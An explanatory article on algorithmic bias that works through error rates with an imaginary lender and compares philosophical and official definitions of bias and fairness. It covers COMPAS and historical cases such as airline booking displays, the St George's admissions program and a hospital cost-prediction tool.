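# Algorithmic bias and the difference between individual and group fairness

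## Scores, thresholds and error rates

Algorithmic bias is unfairness in how a computer system treats people. Standard examples include a résumé filter that marks down women and a face-recognition program that fails more often on darker skin. The subject drew much research after 2016, when the news website ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Yet Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, which was the tool's measure of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts that both findings were correct, and much of the argument since has been about which of them matters.

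Readers need only a few quantities to follow that argument, and they can count them from a small table. These quantities apply to any system that predicts something about people and helps decide who gets a benefit or a burden, such as a loan, a job, a university place or bail.

### From a score to a decision

A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay. It has some facts about her, called features, such as her income and credit history. A model, which is a formula that engineers fit to the records of past borrowers, turns these features into a single number, the score. A score can be simple. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of body mass index, which reduces a person's weight and height to one number that a doctor might read as a rough sign of diabetes risk.

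The most useful kind of score is a probability. A score of 60 then means that 60 in 100 people with the applicant's features would repay. Each applicant will either repay or not, so a score can be accurate across many people and still mislead about any one of them.

To turn a score into a decision, someone has to pick a threshold, the cut-off at which the decision changes. A bank might lend to everyone who scores 50 or more, and a court might detain every defendant who scores above 4 on a risk scale. The threshold can differ between groups. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) describes a rule under which a court would detain white defendants who score above 4, but Black defendants only if they score above 6.

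An imaginary lender has 200 applicants, split into two groups of 100, A and B. The groups differ in a protected attribute, which is a trait such as race, sex, age or disability on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. In group A, 60 people would repay a loan, compared with 40 in group B. These shares, 60 and 40 per cent, are the groups' base rates. The reason they differ matters a great deal, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

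The lender's model sorts the applicants into three score bands.

| Score | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | 36 | 20 | 18 |
| 60 | 30 | 18 | 15 | 9 |
| 20 | 30 | 6 | 65 | 13 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 100 | 40 |

The score is accurate for both groups in each band. Nine in ten of the people who score 90 would repay, whether they belong to A or B, and the score is just as accurate at 60 and 20. The groups differ in how many of their members fall in each band.

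The example treats who "would repay" as a plain fact, but anyone using real records has to define repayment. *Classification* analyses credit scores that the US Federal Reserve published for about 174,000 people. The outcome in those data was whether, during a set period, a person had fallen 90 days or more behind on at least one account, or had acquired a public record item or a new collection account. A different definition would have produced different base rates.

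### Reading the table

The lender approves everyone who scores 50 or more, which covers the top two bands. The two-by-two tables shown here side by side, one for each group, compare the lender's decisions with whether applicants would have repaid.

| | A: would repay | A: would default | B: would repay | B: would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (predicted to repay) | 54 | 16 | 27 | 8 |
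| Refused (predicted to default) | 6 | 24 | 13 | 52 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

"Positive" here means a prediction that the person will repay. In group A, the lender approved 54 people who would repay (true positives) and 16 who would default (false positives). It turned away 6 who would repay (false negatives) and 24 who would default (true negatives).

A rate is one of these counts divided by the number of people in a larger group, and most confusion about error rates comes from using the wrong group.

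| Rate | Divide by | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | everyone in the group | 70/100 = 70% | 35/100 = 35% |
| True positive rate | those who would repay | 54/60 = 90% | 27/40 = 67.5% |
| False negative rate | those who would repay | 6/60 = 10% | 13/40 = 32.5% |
| False positive rate | those who would default | 16/40 = 40% | 8/60 = 13% |
| Positive predictive value | those approved | 54/70 = 77% | 27/35 = 77% |

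Let Y = 1 when a person would repay and Ŷ = 1 when the system predicts that she will. The true positive rate is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), the probability of approval given that the person would repay. The bar means "given." The false positive rate is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0). Swapping the two sides of the bar in the true positive rate gives a different quantity, the positive predictive value. This is P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1), the probability that a person would repay given that the lender approved her.

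The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of people who truly lack the trait, here the people who would default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly divides by everyone who received a positive prediction. That would give 16 out of 70 in group A and 8 out of 35 in group B, which is 23 per cent in both, so the groups would look equal. Under the correct definition, group A's rate is three times group B's.

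Overall accuracy hides the difference too. The lender makes 22 mistakes in group A and 21 in group B, so about 78 per cent of its decisions are right in group A and 79 per cent in group B. But most of the mistakes in group A are loans to people who will default, while most in group B are refusals of people who would have repaid. Similarly, ProPublica found that COMPAS had similar overall error rates for Black and white defendants but made very different kinds of error.

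Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A threshold of 50 suits a lender for whom the two mistakes cost the same. Real lenders usually lose far more on a default than they earn in interest on a good loan, and *Classification* supposes, for illustration, that a bad loan costs six times what a good one brings in. A loan is then worth making only if the chance of repayment is above six in seven, or about 86 per cent. At that threshold, only the applicants who scored 90 get loans. The false positive rate falls to 10 per cent in group A and 3 per cent in group B, but the true positive rate also falls, to 60 and 45 per cent, so more good borrowers in both groups are refused. No threshold on this score avoids the trade-off. Avoiding it would take a score that better separates borrowers who will repay from those who will default.

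### What "positive" means

A "positive" is whichever outcome the system is designed to predict, whether that outcome is good or bad. In the lending example that is repayment, so a false positive is a person who gets a loan and defaults. COMPAS predicts reoffending, so a false positive there is a person who is rated as dangerous, and may be kept in jail as a result, but who would not have committed another crime.

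The labels can flip even within lending, because many credit models predict default. If the lender's system did so and its decisions stayed the same, the good borrowers it refuses would become the false positives. The false positive rate would then be 10 per cent in group A and 32.5 per cent in group B, whereas under the old labels group A had the higher rate. A claim that a system has "more false positives" for some group therefore means little unless we know what the system predicts.

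The rest of the vocabulary is also unsettled, and the same criterion often goes by several names. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation" across the field.

### Like cases alike

The objection that good borrowers have a 90 per cent chance of a loan in one group and a 67.5 per cent chance in the other relies on the maxim that like cases should be treated alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this maxim to Plato's *Laws* and Aristotle's *Politics*. Almost nobody rejects it, but it gives no guidance until someone decides which similarities count.

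The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, that the maxim "treat like cases alike" remains "an empty form" until someone establishes which similarities and differences are relevant. Any two people are alike in some respects and different in others. A law against homicide is not unjust for treating red-haired murderers like all the others, but it would be unjust if it treated the insane like the sane. Both verdicts depend on a judgement, made before the maxim is applied, that sanity bears on guilt and hair colour does not.

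In the lending table, whether the groups fare equally depends on which applicants count as alike. If they are alike when the lender approved them both, the groups fare equally, since 77 per cent of approved applicants in each group would repay. If they are alike when they would both repay, the groups fare unequally, since the lender approved 90 per cent of such applicants in one group and 67.5 per cent in the other. For the same reason, both sides in the COMPAS dispute could appeal to the maxim.

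Applying a rule without favouritism does not make the rule fair. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) points out that a trained model will generally return the same output for the same input, so nearly any model is consistent in this limited sense. Hart drew the relevant distinction for law. A judge can impartially apply a statute that bars Black people from public parks, convicting only those who broke it. The statute determines which cases the judge treats as alike, but not whether its categories are just. Binns adds that two applicants from different protected groups count as similar only if we leave the protected attribute out of the comparison, and that nothing in the maxim of treating like cases alike justifies leaving it out. The justification has to come from elsewhere, such as a theory of what people can fairly be held responsible for.

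Westen (1982), in *The Empty Idea of Equality*, concluded more harshly that once outside values have determined who is like whom, the idea of equality adds nothing, and that we should stop talking about it because it only causes confusion. That seems to go too far. The maxim obliges a lender who accepts one applicant and refuses another to give them some difference between the two, even though it doesn't determine whether that difference is a good reason.

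### Two kinds of complaint

A good borrower in group B who was among the 13 the lender refused could object in two ways. She could make a comparative complaint, that she was treated worse than good borrowers in group A, who are rarely refused. She could also make a non-comparative complaint, that she was treated worse than she should have been, because she would have repaid the loan and should have had it however anyone else was treated.

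The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished comparative from noncomparative justice in 1974. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* illustrates the difference with a pie. To know how large a slice John should get, we usually have to know how many others have a claim and how the pie is to be shared. But if someone has already promised John the whole pie, the number of other people is irrelevant. The two kinds of justice can also conflict. When several candidates equally deserve an honour but there aren't enough honours for all of them, honouring only some wrongs the rest by comparison, while honouring nobody gives every candidate less than she deserves.

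The lender could do something similar. If it refused 20 of the good borrowers in group A instead of six, about a third of good borrowers in each group would be refused, and the comparative complaint would largely disappear. But nobody in group B would be better off, and 14 more good borrowers in group A would have the other complaint.

Non-comparative complaints about an algorithm include that it is inaccurate, that nobody can explain its result, or that a human should have made the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bank whose past records happen to include several borrowers named Jamila who defaulted. A model might learn to give applicants with that name lower scores, and the next Jamila could fairly object even if the bank had treated nobody else better. Some scholars use the word "fairness" only for comparative complaints and call the rest matters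 of justice.

The two main families of fairness criteria compare either groups or individuals. Group fairness requires that a chosen rate, such as the approval rate or the true positive rate, be equal or nearly equal across groups. Individual fairness, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues defined mathematically in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), requires that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar decisions.

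## What it means to call a system biased

A common definition of algorithmic bias is design, deliberate or not, that makes a system's outputs unfair. This definition implies that intent is irrelevant, that the fault lies in the design, and that a system is biased only if it treats somebody unfairly. Researchers mostly agree that intent is irrelevant, but they disagree about the other two points.

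The word "unfair" is hard to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "algorithmic fairness" has no special moral meaning and is just ordinary fairness applied to algorithms. If a definition of bias relies on the word "unfair", people who disagree about what fairness requires can therefore also disagree about which systems are biased.

### Systematic and unfair

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave an influential early definition in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They call a computer system biased if it discriminates "systematically and unfairly" against some individuals or groups in favour of others. They consider discrimination unfair when the system denies someone a good, or gives them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. For example, a credit program has reasonable grounds for turning down people who rarely pay their bills, but not for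 marking down people with ethnic surnames.

Friedman and Nissenbaum use two cases to show why bias must be both systematic and unfair. In the first, a random glitch alters the credit record of an applicant with an ethnic surname and lowers her rating. The result is unfair to her, but the glitch was no more likely to affect her or others of her ethnicity than anyone else, so the program is unreliable but not biased. The second case is the Patriot missile, which the United States used against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Its software relied on an internal clock to predict where a Scud would be, and the prediction grew less accurate the longer the system ran. The error was systematic and contributed to the deaths of 28 Americans at Dhahran, but Friedman and Nissenbaum don't call it bias because it involved no unfairness.

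Under the common definition, a system is biased if it is badly designed and its output is unfair. A program that lets a random fault corrupt a record arguably meets that definition. Requiring the unfairness to be systematic excludes such random faults. A systematic pattern need not target a protected group. A bank's model that marks down every applicant named Jamila is systematically unfair, even though people who share a first name aren't a group in any legal sense.

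### Deviation from a standard

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" in an older, more neutral sense to mean any deviation from a standard. An estimate is statistically biased if it departs from the true value for a population, and a judgement is morally biased if it departs from a moral norm. When they wrote, women made up 7.8 per cent of US aerospace engineers and 97 per cent of speech and language pathologists. Both professions are statistically biased relative to the population. To know whether either is morally biased, we would need a moral standard and some facts about why people enter or avoid these jobs.

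The same system can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. A self-driving car that learned only in Pittsburgh might match driving there perfectly and still be biased relative to driving across the United States. The imaginary lender is unbiased by the standard that approved applicants should repay equally often in both groups, but biased by the standard that good borrowers should have the same chance of approval whatever their group.

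Developers sometimes have reason to make a model statistically biased so that it won't be morally biased. Danks and London imagine an algorithm that helps allocate healthcare, and so affects who will be healthy in future. If the present distribution is unjust, a model that learns it accurately will help preserve it. The developers might therefore introduce statistical bias by training the model on data that reflect the distribution they think is right instead of the existing one.

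Sometimes no available system is unbiased by every standard. Suppose that a trait such as sex helps to predict an outcome but the law forbids its use. A model that uses the trait violates the legal standard, while one that ignores it departs from the statistical standard. Danks and London conclude that calling a system biased is "uninformative" unless we also say which norm it departs from, how far, and whether the departure is objectionable. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) similarly hold in *The Gold in Bias* that bias is meaningful only relative to a goal or reference and is not an intrinsic property of a system.

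Philosophers disagree about whether to keep the neutral sense. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, defends a "functional" account, on which a bias is whatever steers a mind or machine to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. One useful bias is our visual system's assumption that light comes from above, which makes us see certain patterns of shading as bumps and others as hollows. Thomas Kelly argued in 2022 that bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm, so it is always bad in some way. His definition resembles Danks and London's, except that they allow any standard and he allows only norms that really bind us.

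Choosing between the neutral sense and Kelly's is partly a choice of words, because someone who uses the neutral sense still has to say which biases are objectionable, and someone who follows Kelly has to say which norms are genuine. But the choice has practical effects. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer argue in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (2025) that people hear "biased" as an accusation whatever the speaker meant, and that removing the word's negative meaning could weaken a valuable social norm against discrimination.

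### Whether intent matters

Johnson describes a woman named Mary who applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics and is rejected by all three. The first evaluator has written books arguing that women are naturally worse than men at abstract thinking. The second sincerely believes in equality but feels that Mary is less suitable, for reasons that wouldn't survive scrutiny. The third is a computer program trained on records of past students who went on to successful careers, most of whom were men. In each case, Mary is judged unsuitable because she is a woman. If bias required intent, only the first evaluator would clearly be biased, even though all three rejected her for the same bad reason.

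The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also does not treat intent as necessary for bias. Its guidance, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), states that bias can enter a system "purposefully or inadvertently" and can do harm "regardless of intent".

In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) separates the question of who is responsible for a bias from the question of where in the system it lies. A model may be biased even if its programmers meant well, and a bias in a dataset doesn't tell us whether the people who gathered the data were at fault.

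Fault also comes in degrees. Following the philosopher Heather Douglas, Stinson distinguishes recklessness, which is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, from negligence, which is failing to notice a risk one should have noticed. Her example of negligence is a 2016 study by Wu and Zhang, who trained a program to predict "criminality" from photographs of faces. They apparently foresaw no harm. But there was ample evidence that courts and police often discriminate in deciding whom to suspect and convict, and Stinson thinks Wu and Zhang should have known their work could be harmful.

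It is less clear whether intent affects only blame or also how wrong an action is. Muralidharan and colleagues discuss the literacy tests that US officials once used to stop Black citizens from voting. Those officials acted wrongly and deserved blame. But the researchers argue that if deliberately disadvantaging a group is wrong in some situation, doing it by accident is wrong too, and only the blame can differ.

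A citizen who is kept from voting by a test loses the same thing whether officials meant to exclude them or not. But some philosophers think that discrimination is wrong partly because it is disrespectful, and keeping someone from voting on purpose seems more disrespectful than doing so by mistake. Intent might therefore make the wrong worse, but it wouldn't make the test more biased, because the same questions and pass mark exclude the same people whatever the officials intended.

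*Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* (2023) observes that computer scientists, legal scholars and ethicists often mean different things by "bias". One reason people from different fields misunderstand each other is that courts sometimes need to know what someone intended.

### Data, design and use

In June 2020 a picture circulated on Twitter showing that a program for sharpening blurry photographs had turned a recognisable photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are biased. He wrote that the same system would make everyone look African if engineers trained it on pictures from Senegal. If LeCun's explanation held in general, the common definition would be wrong in treating design as a cause of bias.

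Stinson argues that algorithms, not just data, can be at fault. By "algorithm" she means a set of rules for a particular task, which is more than abstract mathematics but less than a computer system in its social setting. Her simplest example is alphabetical order, which school boards in the Toronto area used to assign pupils to online classes in the 2020–21 school year. The boards were slow to hire teachers, so classes for pupils at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late. The pupils whose surnames began with Z were overwhelmingly Chinese-Canadian. Correcting the data would not have helped, because the data were people's real names.

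Stinson also supervised a university exam in which all but one of about 80 students with surnames beginning with Z were Asian. The university had used alphabetical order there too, but this disadvantaged nobody because every exam hall had the same desks and lighting. Judging by her two examples, bias seems to depend as much on how an algorithm is used as on the algorithm itself, since alphabetical order discriminated when teachers were scarce but was harmless when there were enough desks for everyone.

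K-means, a standard method for sorting data into a chosen number of clusters, is a better example of a fault in the design. It places a centre in each cluster to minimise the sum of the squared distances from each data point to its nearest centre. Suppose planners use it to site two clinics along a road, with 50 households at kilometre 0, 50 at kilometre 10, and ten, all from a minority, at kilometre 20.

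| Clinic sites | Sum of squared distances | Majority's greatest distance | Minority's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilometres 0 and 11.7 (chosen by k-means) | 833 | 1.7 km | 8.3 km |
| Kilometres 5 and 20 (one for each group) | 2,500 | 5 km | 0 km |

The data are accurate and complete. The minority lives far from a clinic because the planners chose to minimise a total, and the larger group counts for more in that total. Stinson reports that Ghadiri and colleagues studied a similar example in 2021 and changed the objective so that each group got a centre of its own. Someone who cares only about the total might still prefer the original sites, so calling those sites unfair requires a standard other than the total.

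The protest slogan in Stinson's title comes from a case with higher stakes. In 2020, the pandemic led to the cancellation of A-levels, the exams British universities use to select students, and officials used an algorithm to adjust the grades teachers had given. It relied heavily on each school's past results. If no pupil at a school had ever earned an A*, the top grade, the algorithm could not award one to anyone there, however good the pupil's own record. On average, pupils at fee-paying schools gained, while pupils at state schools in poor neighbourhoods lost. Stinson attributes the problem to the model rather than the data, which included every school's exam history.

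LeCun's explanation is therefore true of some systems but not all. Other biases come from neither the data nor the design. Danks and London point out that a system built for a research hospital may allocate care badly in a rural clinic, because it assumes resources the clinic doesn't have. They admit that one could call this the user's bias rather than the algorithm's.

The lender can change how unequally it treats good borrowers without altering its model. Raising its threshold from 50 to 86 narrows the gap between the groups' true positive rates from 22.5 to 15 percentage points. Bias is therefore better judged for a particular use of a system than for the system in itself.

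### When the predictions are accurate

Muralidharan and colleagues describe a bank whose algorithm approves loans for an ethnic minority less often than for the majority, which adds to racial inequality in wealth. The difference disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history. Discrimination in schools, housing and work has left members of the minority worse off on these measures, so they really are less likely to repay. Some would say the algorithm is unbiased because it accurately predicts repayment. Others would call it biased because it worsens an unjust inequality, or because injustice helped determine who can repay.

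The three philosophers object that prominent definitions settle this question by assumption. Under one definition they quote, an algorithm is biased if it compounds existing inequities; under another, if its use may have a "disproportionately adverse impact" on protected classes. When used to accuse, such definitions presuppose egalitarianism, the view that inequality is bad in itself. Among those with other views of justice, prioritarians give most weight to the wellbeing of the worst off, sufficientarians want everyone to have enough, and libertarians object only to distributions that result from force, theft or fraud.

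The definitions also assume that contributing to an injustice is always wrong. Muralidharan and colleagues offer Taylor Swift as a counterexample. She benefits from prejudices, including those about race and looks, and every ticket she sells arguably widens an unjust inequality. But it is hard to believe that she acts wrongly by selling tickets, even if the state should tax the proceeds.

Disagreements about what makes a system biased matter, some argue, because calling a system biased is often a demand that someone change it. On this view, regulators or campaigners who use power to press a moral demand that others could reasonably reject are imposing their will on those people. A disagreement counts as reasonable only if it would persist among well-motivated people who reasoned flawlessly from equally good evidence.

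In one medical example, human graders catch 90 per cent of serious cases of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. A new algorithm would catch 97 per cent of cases in ethnic group M and all cases in everyone else. Group M already receives only 7.3 per cent of referrals to specialists, although its members make up at least 20 per cent of diabetics, because injustice makes it harder for them to attend screening. For every 1,000 referrals made by human graders, the algorithm would increase group M's referrals from 73 to about 79, and everyone else's from 927 to 1,030. Group M's share would fall to 7.1 per cent even though more of its members got help. Egalitarians would object to this, but sufficientarians need not, so Muralidharan and colleagues think we shouldn't publicly call the algorithm biased.

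If the algorithm caught only 89 per cent of cases in group M, it would do worse than the graders. Doctors who used it on everyone would fail to give those patients the normal standard of care, which any reasonable view would condemn. From such cases, the three philosophers derive a definition with three conditions. An algorithm is biased against a group if:

- it is less accurate for that group than for others;
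- its use violates distributive justice even by the most permissive reasonable standard; and
- nobody could reasonably deny that the violation involves the algorithm's users shirking their responsibilities.

By this definition, the bank's algorithm is not biased if it is equally accurate for both groups. This follows from the first condition alone, so the dispute about egalitarianism doesn't affect the result. The first condition is also ambiguous. The imaginary lender is slightly less accurate for group A when measured by the share of all its decisions that are correct, but much less accurate for group B when measured by true positive rates. Muralidharan and colleagues define accuracy as closeness to reality, but this definition doesn't determine which measure to use.

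A system may be biased even if it is equally accurate for every group. Suppose an employer trains a program to predict whom its managers would hire, and the managers rarely hire women. The program could predict their choices equally well for men and women while rejecting women for no good reason. It seems right to measure its accuracy against who would do the job well instead, but choosing what the program should predict is a moral judgement, and defining bias as unequal accuracy gives no guidance on how to make it.

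The other two conditions are better suited to deciding when a regulator may demand a change. Muralidharan and colleagues accept that an algorithm can be objectionably biased even when we may not publicly call it biased. The requirement doesn't apply to philosophical discussion, or to a chief executive who decides that her own company's algorithm is too biased to use. It is therefore odd to build the requirement into a definition of bias, since whether a system wrongs people shouldn't depend on who is complaining. The requirement also gives the benefit of the doubt to whoever runs the system, at the expense of the people the system disadvantages.

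However, their medical example supports the idea that bias depends on use. Doctors could use the 89 per cent algorithm for patients outside group M and keep human graders for patients in the group. Nobody would then receive worse care than before. The program would be biased if doctors used it on everyone, but not if they used it selectively.

### Official definitions

*Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a report by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), defines bias neutrally, as a "systematic difference in treatment" of some objects, people or groups compared with others. By that definition, every system that sorts things into categories is biased, since it gives different things different labels. The report uses "bias" for a system's inputs and components and "unfairness" for its effects on people.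 It does not define fairness, on the grounds that ideas of fairness vary too much between cultures and settings.

Two examples in the ISO/IEC report show the difference between bias and unfairness. A university that favours applicants with relevant qualifications is biased but can be fair. A policy of rejecting every candidate is unbiased because it treats everyone the same, but qualified candidates could still call it unfair. Their complaint would be non-comparative, since nobody else fared better.

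Schwartz and colleagues start from a different ISO definition, which describes bias as the degree to which a reference value "deviates from the truth". Under this definition, an AI system is biased if it is systematically inaccurate. They consider this too narrow to cover all the risks, and add biases that come from institutions and human judgement. They also note that bias can emerge while people are using a system, which the common definition leaves out because it focuses on design.

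The choice of definition makes a difference to the accurate bank.

| Definition | What bias is | Is the bank's algorithm biased? |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Systematic and unfair discrimination | Not if income and credit history are reasonable grounds |
| Danks and London | Deviation from a standard | Yes by equal approval rates, no by accuracy |
| ISO/IEC | Systematic difference in treatment | Yes, but it may still be fair |
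| Statistical sense in Schwartz and colleagues | Systematic inaccuracy | No |
| Muralidharan and colleagues | Unequal accuracy that is indisputably unjust | No, if it is equally accurate for both groups |

### Definitions in published research

Researchers who measure bias often don't define it. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed ten years of research from four major venues in AI, language processing and fairness. Keyword searches returned 727 papers to screen, including the first 250 Google Scholar results for each of two venues. Ghosh and Wilson kept 189 that dealt with biases related to human identity and recorded whether and how each one defined bias.

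By their count, 155 of the 189 papers (82 per cent) had no working definition of bias. Of these, 61 gave only examples, such as a translation program that assumes a doctor is male, and 94 gave only mathematics. The other 34 papers defined bias explicitly in words.

This count is harsh on the 94 mathematical papers. One of them precisely defines gender bias in image searches as the difference between the numbers of images of men and women, scaled to allow comparison. But this definition doesn't explain why equal numbers are the right standard, rather than, say, the proportions of men and women who do a job. The more serious problem is that many researchers choose a standard without defending it.

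Ghosh and Wilson also found that 151 papers studied gender, compared with 57 on race or ethnicity and 39 on age. Some researchers explained that data with gender labels were easier to find. It is unclear from the review whether definitions are becoming more common. According to its abstract, 94 of the 155 papers without a definition were from the last five years, but its introduction gives the figures as 74 of 136.

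Ghosh and Wilson warn against assuming that all bias is bad. A model that offered flu vaccines first to older adults and young children would be biased by age, but removing that bias would make the model worse because those groups are at greater risk.

### What remains of the common definition

A definition of bias should cover accidental as well as deliberate bias, because intent affects how much blame people deserve, and perhaps how seriously they have wronged someone, but not whether the system is biased. It should also cover more than a system's design, since a well-designed system can become biased when someone applies it to the wrong people or picks a bad threshold. Defining bias as unfair outputs is closer to what most people mean by the word than a neutral definition would be, but the unfairness has to be systematic, and anyone who alleges it should say which standard the system violates.

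A critic of the accurate bank might say that it should approve both groups at the same rate, or that it should lend to everyone whose low income results from discrimination. These standards would require different changes to the algorithm, and the critic would have to defend whichever one she chose. The bank would have to defend its own standard too. Accurate predictions show that it has measured the risk of default correctly, but not that people whom discrimination has already made poorer should bear the cost of that risk.

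## How bias enters a system, intended or not

The people who build a lending model decide what it will predict, which past borrowers it will learn from, which facts about an applicant it may use, and how it will turn those facts into a score. Someone then sets a threshold and decides where and for which applicants to use the model. Each of these choices can make the system unfair, and the people who make them often mean no harm.

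### Two ways to sort the causes

Friedman and Nissenbaum sort biases by how they arise. Preexisting bias is present in society or in the designers' attitudes before anyone writes code. Technical bias comes from solving a design problem, such as fitting a long list onto a small screen or reducing a human judgement to a formula. Emergent bias appears once people use the system, because the users or their society differ from what the designers expected. These categories don't separate intended from unintended bias, since designers can build in a prejudice on purpose or without noticing.

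In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London list five sources of bias. Three are technical: the training data, the algorithm's "focus" (which information it uses or ignores) and its processing. The other two are using the system in a context its designers didn't intend and misinterpreting its output. The table applies both schemes to the imaginary lender.

| Choice | How it could go wrong for the lender | Friedman and Nissenbaum | Danks and London |
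|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The model predicts debt-collection cases, and collectors pursue group B harder | Preexisting | Training data or interpretation |
| Training data | The records come from loan officers who distrusted group B | Preexisting | Training data |
| Inputs | Postcode reveals who belongs to group B | Preexisting | Focus |
| Learning method | The formula gives little weight to evidence about small groups | Technical | Processing |
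| Threshold | The cut-off excludes many good borrowers in group B | Technical | No clear place |
| Setting of use | The bank applies a model built in one city to another | Emergent | Transfer context |

The boundaries between types of bias are blurred, because the same failure can be classed differently depending on what a system's makers intended it for. A self-driving car built for the United States would drive badly in Britain, where traffic keeps to the left. Danks and London call this transfer bias. If the makers had meant the car to drive anywhere in the world, the same failure would be a fault in the training data.

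Bias can come from the learning method as well as from the data. Many methods use smoothing, which pulls an estimate towards the average when there is little evidence. Suppose that half of all past borrowers repaid, and that a lender smooths each group's record by adding ten imaginary borrowers, five of whom repaid. If 900 of 1,000 real borrowers in a large group repaid, the estimate for that group is 905 out of 1,010, or about 90 per cent. If nine of ten borrowers in a small group repaid, the estimate is 14 out of 20, or 70 per cent. With a threshold of 86 per cent, the lender would approve the large group and refuse the small one, although both have the same repayment rate. Smoothing is still sensible, because nine borrowers out of only ten might have repaid by luck. Danks and London point out that engineers often accept such a statistical bias to guard against errors in the data.

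Their example of misinterpretation is a surveillance system that gives each person a "surveillance value". The value might measure the chance that the person is doing something suspicious, how closely they resemble known offenders, or only how unsure the system is about who they are. Operators who mistook uncertainty for suspicion would watch the wrong people.

### A display that favoured its owners

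Airline booking is a clear case of deliberate bias. In the 1980s, American Airlines' Sabre and United's Apollo dominated the American market for reservation systems. A travel agent typed in a journey and received a ranked list of flights, two to five per screen. Friedman and Nissenbaum report that agents made 90 per cent of their bookings from the first screen, so even a small advantage in the ranking was very valuable.

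Both systems ranked their owners' flights higher. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress in 1983 that the preferential display, and the market share it brought, was the competitive reason for creating Sabre. The following year US regulators banned airlines from ranking flights by carrier.

The systems kept a less obvious preference for journeys on a single airline, which seems convenient for passengers. Friedman and Nissenbaum imagine a traveller who flies American from Phoenix to New York and changes planes there for London. She has to change planes whichever airline she takes across the Atlantic, but the system would rank American's flight to London above British Airways'. The rule therefore penalised foreign airlines, which had few flights within the United States. In a system that listed only domestic airlines with similar networks, the same rule might have harmed nobody.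 If the operators later added foreign carriers, Friedman and Nissenbaum would call the resulting bias emergent.

Without Crandall's testimony, it would have been hard to tell from a rule like this whether anyone meant to hurt competitors.

### Copying the admissions staff

In the 1970s, Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to screen applications, which took him and his colleagues a long time to read. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he also hoped to make the process fairer by removing inconsistencies between assessors. He studied how the staff chose candidates and adjusted the program until, in 1979, its gradings agreed with theirs 90 to 95 per cent of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

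The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average. Two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) gives the commission's estimate that the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants each year purely because of sex or race. According to Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988), the record of a parliamentary answer, the school accepted that the bias was proven and revised its admissions procedures. It offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected.

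Franglen's test couldn't have revealed the problem, because he compared the program with the assessors, and the more closely it copied their prejudices, the better it scored. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no bias beyond the staff's own. But it applied the staff's habits to every applicant, and IEEE Spectrum reports that many employees regarded its decisions as beyond question.

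The program also made discrimination easier to prove, because the commission could read its rules. St George's was probably not the worst offender, since 12 per cent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School, where no program had recorded how staff chose.

Intent is harder to judge here than in the airline case. Franglen seems to have wanted consistency, but anyone who read the rules could see the deductions. Internal reviewers noticed that name and birthplace affected the scores, and he assured them that the effect was marginal. In Stinson's terms, keeping the program after that looks more like recklessness than negligence.

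### Predicting cost instead of illness

Taking points off for a surname, as St George's did, was indefensible. American hospitals made a more reasonable choice when they used predicted medical costs to decide who needed extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial tool that selects patients for programmes offering dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimated that such tools covered about 200 million Americans a year.

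One study examined 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for a care programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, about 26 per cent more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

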